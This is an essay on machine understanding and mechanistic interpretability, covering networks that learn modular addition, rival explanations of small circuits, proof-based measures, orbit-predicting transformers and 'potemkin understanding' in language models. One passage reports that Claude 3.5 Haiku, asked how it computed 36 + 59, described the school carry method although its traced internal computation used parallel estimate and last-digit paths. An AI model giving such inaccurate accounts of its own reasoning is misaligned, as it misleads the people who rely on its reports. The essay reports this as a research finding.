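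Dretske's condition needs more care when applied to things that people don't make. A girl can understand the phases of the moon without knowing how the moon formed, but she can reproduce the phases by carrying a ball around her head in a room with one lamp. The condition is plausible if it requires a person to know how to produce the behaviour she claims to understand, rather than the object that shows it.

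## Networks that add, and how their workings were explained

Like Dretske's son with his television kit, people who train a neural network to add make a machine without knowing how it works.

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own factors, called weights, and adds up the results. Many neurons then replace a negative total with zero. Programmers choose how many layers and neurons there are, but not the weights, which start out random. A training program compares the network's answers on many examples with the correct ones, and changes every weight slightly to make the errors smaller. After thousands of rounds, the network may answer very well. Its makers can print out every weight, much as Jonas and Kording could record every transistor, but nobody had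 a purpose in mind for any of them, so no designer can explain what each weight is for.

A mechanistic explanation of a network describes which of its internal parts compute what. Addition is a good task to explain this way because everybody knows the right answers and it is small enough to check completely.

### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, the numbers start again at zero after reaching a fixed limit, as the hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 plus 20 is 7. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) recount in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a researcher went on holiday and left a small network training on such sums, although it seemed only to have memorised its examples. By the time the researcher came back, the network could also do sums it had not been trained on. Alethea Power and others reported this delayed success in 2022, and researchers call it grokking.

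Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does. They studied a small transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, with roughly 227,000 weights. A transformer has ordinary neurons and a mechanism called attention, which carries information from one place in the input to another. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums of two numbers modulo 113. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, like the geometry student with his memorised theorems. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it got nearly all the others right too.

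By then the network was using a method that no one had programmed.

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle x = 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, which give a position on a circle. The number b becomes an angle y in the same way.
2. It adds the angles without ever handling them directly, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
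3. It scores every possible answer c, whose angle is z, by cos(x + y − z). This is 1 when c is the right answer and less for any other. The answer with the highest score wins.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours. Each hour on a clock face is 30 degrees, so 10 is 300 degrees and 3 is 90 degrees. The cosine and sine of 300 degrees are 0.5 and −0.866, and those of 90 degrees are 0 and 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The answer 1 o'clock gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.866, and 7, opposite 1 on the clock, gets −1.

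With 113 hours on the clock, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to tell apart reliably. The network avoids this problem by using five frequencies at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, one step moves the hand about 45 degrees, so the neighbours score much lower, but an answer that is wrong by 8 puts the hand in almost the same place as the right one. The other frequencies rule that answer out. The table shows the scores if all five frequencies count equally, although in the network some count more than others.

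| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Wrong by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Wrong by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Nanda and colleagues first noticed the method because values throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. A sum of five cosines of the kind in step 3 accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. But regular waves had also appeared in the microprocessor, where they explained little, so the researchers then changed the network to see what happened. Each test below measures the loss, which rises as the network assigns less probability to the right answer.

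| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in its scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry the sines and cosines of the sum | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten patterns and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7, so the network does worse than chance without the ten patterns. Jonas and Kording had also removed parts one at a time, but they had no idea beforehand which ones should matter. Here the explanation predicted which parts the network needed and which it didn't, and either prediction could have been wrong.

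In the third and fourth rows, the simplified network does better than the real one. This is a slight problem for the explanation, because a faithful explanation describes what a system does, including its mistakes. The discrepancy is tiny here, since the real network makes almost none. For a network that made more mistakes, a simplified description could hide the ones a user needs to know about.

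The explanation also showed when the network developed its method, which nobody could tell from its test results. By tracking how much of the network's performance depended on the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the method formed gradually between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, while the network still did badly on new sums. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training cleared away the memorised answers. However, they could not predict when such an improvement would come.

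A researcher finds waves like these only if she looks for the right ones. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, and for some time their method looked much messier than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from the analysis, which used waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. For example, 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁸. The powers repeat every 6 steps, so 3⁸ is the same as 3², which is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 6 times 5 is 30, which leaves 2 when divided by 7. When a researcher relabels the numbers by their exponents, the multiplying network turns out to use a few clean frequencies too. Researchers already had all the weights, but nobody had thought of the relabelling, much as the classmate in the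 geometry lesson had to think of cutting up the pentagon.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use a different method, which they call the Pizza. These networks also place the numbers on circles, but they take the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, instead of adding the two angles.

On the clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way out from the centre. The midpoint between 11 and 2 lies in the same direction but further out. Every pair of hours that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line or on its continuation through the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, because their midpoints all lie at the centre. For example, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as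 1 and 7, but their sums differ. In the notation used above, the Clock's score for an answer is cos(x + y − z), and the Pizza's is the same cosine multiplied by |cos((x − y)/2)|, which is zero when x and y are opposite.

Intact networks of both kinds add perfectly, because a pair of numbers that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on the others. To tell them apart, Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle. A Clock network then did equally well however far apart the two numbers were, but a Pizza network failed at particular distances and got only 33 per cent of sums right. The Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula for 75 per cent.

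Which method a network learns depends on how it is built. The more a network can use attention, the more likely it is to learn the Clock, while wider layers of neurons make the Pizza more likely. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers on circles. The others arranged them along lines or twisted curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

A correct explanation of one network may be wrong for another that gives the same answers and differs only in its attention. How much this matters depends on how detailed a description one wants. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract method behind the variants, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometry in a network that receives and produces pictures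 of numbers. Someone who knows only what the variants have in common can explain why they all use circles, but can't predict which sums will go wrong when one of them loses a circle.

### Many explanations of one network

Zhong's two explanations belong to two different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers' usual tests would single out one explanation for one network. They chose networks small enough to try every possibility. One had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and a single output. It computed "exclusive or", so it output 1 if exactly one of its inputs was 1. There are several ways to compute this from simpler steps. A network might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

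Méloux and colleagues found 85 different parts of this network that could each do the whole job alone, and on average 536 consistent ways of reading each part as a series of logical steps. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible by the team's definition. They also started from two candidate methods and looked for each inside the network. They found both, in a total of 159 places, and in each place changing the network's internal values had exactly the effect that the method predicted. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found the first way rose from 38 to 910,000. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

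The 85 parts are perhaps the least worrying of these results, because showing that one part of a network would be sufficient alone doesn't show that the rest is idle. An aeroplane with four engines may be able to fly on any two, but that doesn't mean there are six rival accounts of how it flies with all four running. The 536 readings are a more serious problem, but a network with only four possible inputs provides very little to test an explanation against. The explanation of the addition network has to fit 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of two numbers and a possible answer. Probably far fewer rival explanations would fit them all, though nobody has shown that only one would. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks has to demonstrate it. Teaching a network up to four logical tasks instead of one did reduce the number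 of explanations, which is some reason for hope.

They also ask whether we need a single explanation. One could accept any explanation that predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Elgin could agree, since she requires an account to be at least as reasonable as any available alternative, and two accounts can be equally reasonable. But if two explanations imply different answers to some what-if question, at most one can be right about it, and the pizza networks show that people may not think of that question until somebody proposes the rival explanation.

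### The length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) try to measure how good an explanation of a network is by how much it shortens a proof that the network is accurate.

Their networks return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, rather than adding. Trying all 16.8 million inputs would prove how accurate such a network is without requiring any understanding of it, but would take an enormous number of steps. A person who knows how the network works can take shortcuts. Gross and colleagues found that it uses attention to give each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, and then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers could therefore prove that if the network is correct on certain simple inputs with at most three different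 numbers, it is also correct on many untested inputs.

| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it tries every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the network divides into three separate paths | about 34 million | 95% |
| How attention and copying work within those paths | about 2 million | 70% |

The figures are averages over 151 networks. In the bottom row, the network is as accurate as before, but the proof can no longer show it. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume that the omitted part lowers accuracy as much as possible. Gross and colleagues therefore use two measures, the length of the proof and how close its guarantee comes to the real accuracy. The second is needed because a proof can be very short if it guarantees nothing. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually better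 when the simplified description fitted the network more closely, which suggests that the measure tracks faithfulness.

This measure is harsh, though, because small unexplained irregularities in several parts of a network usually cancel out, but a proof cannot assume they do unless someone can say why. In one version of the short proof, the guarantee fell to about three correct answers in a million. Gross and colleagues concede that there may often be no short explanation for why such irregularities cancel out. They also say that their proofs taught them nothing strikingly new about the networks, whereas the explanation of the addition network had cleared up a puzzle about training.

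Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the same standard to addition and found a gap in the earlier explanations. Nanda's and Zhong's groups had both shown what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but they had checked the step between by running it on every input. By Gross's standard that amounts to no understanding of the step at all. For Pizza networks, Yip and colleagues could fill the gap. If s is the angle of the sum and z that of a possible answer, then over a full turn

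∫ max(0, cos(s/2 + φ)) cos(z + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − z)

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The left-hand side is the area under a curve, and each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of that area. With enough neurons, spread evenly round the circle, the rectangles add up to roughly the right area. A researcher can then put an upper limit on the error by checking how the neurons are spread, without running any sums. The formula also explains why the layer needs many neurons that all do nearly the same thing, which running every sum would not explain.

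### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has proposed that understanding is a kind of compression. As Wei summarises this view, a person who understands something has a compact representation of its structure, from which she can recover whatever she needs to know, rather than a long list of separate facts. In the geometry example, the classmate could recover facts about pentagons that were not on the list the student had stored.

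Gross's measure is similar in spirit, since a short proof is possible only if a few facts about a network can replace many. But it matters what someone compresses. The shortest description of the addition network's answers is "add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more". This rule gives every answer correctly, but it would be equally true of a pocket calculator programmed to do the same. A person who has only this rule understands modular addition but knows nothing about the network's insides, so she can't predict what would happen if a frequency were missing. A proof in Gross's sense also has to show that the network's particular weights produce answers that follow the rule.

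Compression in Wilkenfeld's sense and proof also treat omissions differently. Compression may drop whatever is irrelevant to a person's purposes, as the ideal gas law drops the attraction between molecules. In a proof, every omission counts against the explanation until someone shows that it is harmless. That standard is too strict for most purposes, since we would still say that chemists understand a gas even if they can't bound the error for every conceivable arrangement of its molecules. It may be about right for a network that controls something dangerous.

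However, proof length measures how much there is in an explanation to grasp, and doesn't show whether anyone has grasped it. A computer checks these proofs, and a person could have a very short one without being able to follow it. Wilkenfeld's version requires that the person be able to use the compact representation to recover other facts, which is closer to what Elgin and Hills mean by understanding.

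### How Claude added 36 and 59

Large language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. Queloz and Beckmann describe the method and several of the results.

In such a model almost every neuron responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers could not just look at what each one does. They trained a substitute network to imitate the model's computation using units that mostly respond to something a person can name, with only a few active at a time. Then they traced which units affected which others in producing a given answer, and removed the less important connections. The resulting diagram is approximate and covers only one answer, but the researchers could test it by suppressing units. One diagram showed a pregnant patient's symptoms activating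 units for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the model suggested asking her about disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model instead suggested asking about her appetite, a question that fits a disease of the bile ducts.

For 36 + 59, the diagram showed two parallel paths. One estimated the answer as near 92. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer must end in 5. Together they give 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the combined result is right as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

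When asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. A child could learn to add from this reply, but it was false as an account of what had just happened in the model, or at least the diagram shows nothing like it.

Both accounts fit every sum the model gets right. They differ only on what would happen if something changed. In the school method, the tens depend on a carry from the ones. Someone who believed the model's own account would expect damage to the part that handles the ones to upset the carry too, and might expect the answer 85. In the diagram, neither path depends on the other. Damage to the final-digit path should leave an answer in the low nineties with the wrong last digit, and a bad estimate should give an answer that ends in 5 but is wrong by ten, perhaps 85 or 105. A forgotten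 carry could produce 85 but never 105. The accounts also differ on longer numbers. The school method works for any length, while the two paths would need either a much finer estimate or extra paths for the other digits.

Queloz and Beckmann suggest that such a model may rely on separate parts to add and to explain addition. People usually follow the rules they give when they explain a task, although the cyclists who could not place a chain show that people can also do a thing without being able to explain it. Unlike those cyclists, the model gave a fluent and correct explanation of addition. It had presumably learned this from the many descriptions of addition that people have written for one another, none of which are about language models. The explanation is therefore evidence that the model can describe a method, but very weak evidence of which method it uses.

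### Arithmetic in larger models

More recent work has found the circles again in general-purpose models. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 study in which Sheridan Feucht and others examined Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. The model adds with just 28 neurons in one layer, using circles on which the numbers start again after 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle of 5, 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but on the circle of 20 all four are in different places.

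Surprisingly, the model also uses these neurons to answer questions about months. When asked which month comes eight months after June, it turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 into February in later layers. It has a circle of twelve for months, which would give the answer automatically, but doesn't use it for this calculation. Someone who knew only that the model answers such questions correctly would probably have guessed that it used the circle. The two explanations lead to different predictions, because disabling the 28 neurons should impair both plain sums and questions about months, whereas damaging a separate mechanism for months would leave plain sums unaffected.

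This is the kind of compact, general method that Nanda's group found in a network with about 35,000 times fewer weights. In 2025, however, Yaniv Nikankin and others described arithmetic in Llama-3 as a collection of rules of thumb, each of which applies only to a limited range of numbers. Both descriptions may be right, since a model can contain more than one way of doing the same thing. A 2026 study of GPT-2, an older language model, supports this. Researchers searched twenty times for a small part of the model that could do a given task alone, each time discouraging the search from reusing earlier connections, and found several parts with little overlap. Queloz and Beckmann, whose main interest is whether such models themselves understand anything, take the study as a warning that researchers who find a good method in a model, and later see the model answer without it, cannot infer that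 the answer came from a worse one.

These explanations cover very little of a large model. The addition network has one task, and its explanation accounts for nearly everything it does. For large language models, researchers have explained particular tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, and diagrammed single answers. Queloz and Beckmann accept that the largest models are too complex for anyone to reverse-engineer in full. Even stating the coverage as a percentage would be hard, because the same neurons take part in many tasks. An explanation of what 28 of them do in addition doesn't cover what they do in a sentence about the weather. Companies increasingly publish some evidence about a model's inner workings when they release it. A reader may be able to use this evidence to predict how changing one part of the model would affect one sort of answer, but would still have to test almost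 everything else from the outside.

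## A model that predicts orbits without the law of gravity

Researchers can test from the outside whether a large network has learned more than its task required, even when nobody can read its internal workings. Planetary motion suits such a test because astronomers could predict it before they could explain it. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He could predict where Mars would be without knowing what kept it on its path. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from his law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them, or F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The same law also explains tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

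### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity. (A foundation model is one that people train on a broad task and then adapt to others.) They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, ignoring the planets' pull on one another. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next coordinates of the sun and planets, given only their earlier coordinates at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

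Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it a little further to predict forces. A network that already relied on something like Newton's law should need few examples. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression (a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers) on its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas.

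| Sample | Formula | What happens to the force as the planet moves away from the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² | It falls to a quarter when the distance doubles |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | It jumps about but tends to grow |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | Nothing |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | Nothing |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | It alternates between positive and negative |
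| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | Nothing |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample, which seems too strong. Each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network produced all the answers, so the differences between the laws can't reflect anything about the solar systems. A search of this kind returns its best formula even when no short formula fits well. It is safer to conclude that the network's answers follow no simple law.

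As a control, they ran the same search on the answers of a program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. This time the search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so it works when the answers are good enough. But the program was a store of examples, like the table of remembered rounds that players of the sugar factory may have used. It based each answer on the two most similar cases in its training data and did not contain the law either. Recovering Newton's formula from a system's answers therefore doesn't show that the system computes with it.

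The comparison with the control was also a little unfair, because the control program received the masses and the network did not. A light planet and a heavy one follow the same path round the same star, so nobody could work out the force on a planet from its path alone. But this can't explain the whole failure. In the test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which makes the masses irrelevant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and their masses can be worked out from their paths. The formula for that network was m₁/eʳ, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

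Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict orbits well without learning the law of gravity. They fine-tuned networks that had learned to predict legal moves to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but many of the wrong ones allowed exactly the same moves as the right ones. The networks had apparently kept about as much information about the position as they needed to predict legal moves.

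### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa's group had written the coordinates. Vafa's group had divided each axis into 7,000 steps, each with its own symbol. An untrained network has no information about which symbols represent neighbouring steps, so it has to learn this from examples. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's map of space was poor. The best simple reading of its internal values accounted for only 86 per cent of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without an accurate map, a network can't compute distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on their square.

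They therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that it would learn to recover from small errors. It now predicted orbits better than a version that used symbols, but it still did not represent forces precisely. For that, they had to limit how many past positions it could see. Newton's law needs only two. If x₋₁, x₀ and x₁ are a planet's positions at three moments separated by a short time Δt, and r is its distance from a sun of mass M, then

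x₁ ≈ 2x₀ − x₋₁ − (GM/r³)x₀Δt²

The last term is the effect of the sun's pull, without which the planet would continue in a straight line at constant speed. Liu and colleagues trained networks that took different numbers of past positions as input, and tested how much of the variation in various quantities the networks' internal values explained.

| Past positions available | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
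|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

When given a long record of the orbit, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the path and continue the curve, as Kepler did, whereas with a short record it seems to compute the force. The network with the long record represented the force less precisely but predicted the orbit more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them.

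Someone might still prefer the network that works from forces because of how it should respond to a sudden change, such as a collision that alters a planet's speed. Its predictions should be right again as soon as it has two positions from after the collision. A network that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would be mixing points from two different orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the mechanism could work in situations unlike its training data.

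Their remedy also depends on simplified simulations in which the sun always has the same mass, whereas Vafa's stars ranged from half to five times the mass of our sun. Two positions aren't enough to determine a star's mass, so a network would need at least three for those systems.

A network may not use a quantity that can be read from its internal values. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum and could read the pendulum's energy from it almost perfectly. But when they replaced the energy value with one from a different swing, the network's prediction for the next step hardly changed. When they instead attached an output for the highest point of the swing, which depends on the energy, the same replacement changed that output almost exactly as it should. They got similar though weaker results for an orbiting body. Liu and colleagues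 only read values and did not replace them, so their networks may not use the quantities they found. This is less of a concern for the network with two positions, because it can't predict how the path bends without computing something equivalent to the force.

Other researchers have recovered the law from a graph network, which *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts with Vafa's transformer. A graph network represents the bodies and the forces between each pair of them from the start, so its designers have already supplied the idea that bodies act on one another by forces. More data and larger models are apparently not a dependable substitute for this built-in physics. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compares five network designs on eight kinds of physical process and reports that both helped in some conditions but did not reliably make the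 networks work in unfamiliar ones.

### A look-up table and an equation

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, illustrate the philosophical question with two much simpler systems. Both predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table of past observations and answers 83 per cent of test questions correctly. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It gets 76 per cent right because the formula ignores air resistance, which affected the recorded observations. Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects because it scores higher. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance, which is at best implicit in the table.

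Chen and colleagues trace the disagreement to how each scientist interprets the score. Dr Benchmark takes good performance to be at least part of understanding, while Dr Decode takes it to be only indirect evidence. They distinguish two families of theories that could settle the matter. On model-based accounts, understanding depends on what a system has inside, such as a representation of how one thing depends on another, while on ability-based accounts it depends on what the system can do. Either kind of account can include further requirements, such as that the system acquired its representations or abilities in the right way, or that it has conscious experience. Chen and colleagues do not choose between these accounts, but they think any good one should explain what, if anything, is wrong with a look-up table.

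A model-based account explains this easily. But an ability-based account is also compatible with rejecting Dr Benchmark's view, because abilities extend beyond any one test. If someone asks how far a stone falls in 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer unless somebody recorded that time. With the moon's value for g, EQUATION also gives the right answer for the moon, about 3.2 metres in two seconds, while the table's entries are useless there. Hills and Elgin, who tie understanding to abilities, would count these questions too. On their view as well, a test score is therefore only evidence of understanding, unless the test covers everything the ability is supposed to include.

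Queloz and Beckmann show that such a score may be of little use to someone with a hard case. Suppose a doctor consults a model about a puzzling patient and learns that it gets 95 per cent of diagnoses right on a standard test. She wants to know how well it does on cases like this one, but which cases are alike depends on the causes of the disease, which she is still trying to find out.

The two kinds of account differ more clearly on Vafa's control program. With enough stored examples, it could answer almost any question about the force on a planet, at least within the range of those examples. On an ability-based account, it would then understand a good deal, while Dr Decode would see another look-up table. The philosopher Ned Block used a system built from look-up tables to argue that something could imitate intelligence without having any. In practice the difference matters less, because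 no table is large enough for every what-if question, and a system that keeps answering new ones correctly probably contains something more compact than a table.

Chen and colleagues also insist that anyone making a claim about understanding should specify what is understood. The network that saw a hundred positions represents the shape of an orbit accurately and can continue it, so on either account it has some claim to understand orbits, roughly as Kepler did. It has a much weaker claim to understand gravitation. Vafa's experiment tested only its understanding of gravitation, so the result doesn't show that the network had learned nothing about planets.

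### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Vafa's group also gave three large language models of 2025 a planet's path, with the force at ten of its 450 points, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, although these models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked. (The instructions did not mention that the numbers were forces, so a person might have missed this too.)

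*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), a second study with some of the same researchers, looked for this gap between stating and using in many other subjects. It starts from an assumption behind school exams, that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so examiners can infer from a few correct answers that a student understands a concept. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. A language model has "potemkin understanding" if it passes the keystone but still misapplies the concept. The name refers to the villages of Russian legend that were only façades.

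They used definitions as keystones, asking seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether something was an example of the concept, to produce an example, and to edit one so that it did or did not fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When asked about its own answer, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

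| Task | Potemkin rate, average | Lowest for one model | Highest for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The rates in the second and third rows are shares of wrong answers. In the first row, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that share so that guessing would score 1. A rate of 0.55 there means that about 27 per cent of the answers were wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is a bad result for a system that has just given the right definition, but not as bad as it would be if 0.55 were the share of wrong answers.

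The assumption about people is doubtful. The geometry student and Ryle's stupid chess player had both learned correct statements that they could not use. Teachers know that pupils learn definitions by heart, and seldom treat a definition alone as proof of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues also formally define understanding so strictly that a model that passes the keystone but gets even one example wrong has misinterpreted the concept, whereas most philosophers think that understanding comes in degrees. Some of the examples were difficult, such as deciding whether a stranger's post on the website Reddit shows a particular psychological bias. The rates also come from models that their makers have since replaced, so they don't show how often current ones fail.

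Queloz and Beckmann would object to inferring from such failures that a model lacks understanding. The inference is reasonable for people, whose abilities to explain and apply a concept usually go together. A language model, they argue, is more like a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. The notes may contain a good argument, yet the jury may base its verdict on worse ones. Similarly, a model that fails to produce a rhyme may contain a correct procedure for rhyming that other mechanisms overrode. If anything, this explains the main practical finding, that a correct definition from a language model is weak evidence that it will apply the concept correctly.

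### Understanding the world through an opaque model

People may be able to learn something about the world from a network even if the network understands nothing. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* mentions that researchers already use predictive systems to study how unfamiliar proteins fold and the properties of compounds no one has made yet. The researchers often can't say how the system arrived at its answer.

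*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) starts from a puzzle about this practice. Simple, idealized models such as the ideal gas seem to give scientists more understanding than complicated ones, yet many scientists are turning to networks that are both complicated and opaque. One of Sullivan's examples is a medical network that predicts conditions such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than its competitors but is harder to interpret. Scientists therefore seem to be giving up understanding for accuracy.

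Sullivan argues that people can't understand a disease through the network when they lack outside evidence connecting the two, and that opacity itself is not the obstacle. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. Suppose the network's predictions of diabetes rely heavily on certain blood values, and medical research has independently shown how those values relate to the way the body handles sugar. A doctor could then learn something about diabetes from the network without knowing any of its weights. But if its predictions of schizophrenia rely on how often a patient has missed appointments, the doctor could study every neuron in the network and still not know whether missing appointments contributes to the illness, results from it, or merely accompanies it. Without outside evidence, the network provides at most a how-possibly explanation, an account of what might be causing the illness.

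Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this works only for a weak kind of understanding. A doctor who knows which measurements go with which diseases has some understanding of the subject. But explaining why a patient fell ill takes more, and if the explanation is in the network, only someone who understands the network has it. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) report Räz and Beisbart's view that explanatory understanding requires a how-actually explanation, which identifies the real mechanism.

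Sullivan and her critics may be closer than this suggests. In a later restatement, Sullivan says that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on, not the inner details of how it works. Someone who knows those features already understands the model to some extent. The doctor in the example had to know that the network used blood values before she could look for research on them. They therefore disagree mainly about how much of the model a person has to understand.

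Oh and Jin give a reason why understanding the model, however thorough, can't be enough. They distinguish checking whether the model's predictions match what happens from checking whether an explanation of the model is faithful to it. Neither check shows that the model works in the same way as the thing it predicts. A perfect mechanistic explanation of the network given a hundred positions might be that it fits an ellipse and continues the curve. The predictions would be accurate and the explanation faithful, but planets don't move by fitting ellipses to their past positions. To learn what moves them, astronomers need other evidence, such as independent theory or experiments on the phenomenon itself. Without it, the explanation of the network is at best a source of hypotheses. This supports Sullivan on the need for outside evidence, but it also supports Räz and Beisbart, since a person who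 has no idea what the network does has no hypothesis to test.

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) questions Sullivan's comparison of networks with the simplified toy models of science. Jensen treats networks as phenomenological models, a term usually used for models that describe how observed quantities are related without representing the mechanism behind them. Kepler's ellipses are an example. The term seems to suit the orbit networks that are given a long record, though perhaps not the ones given only two positions.

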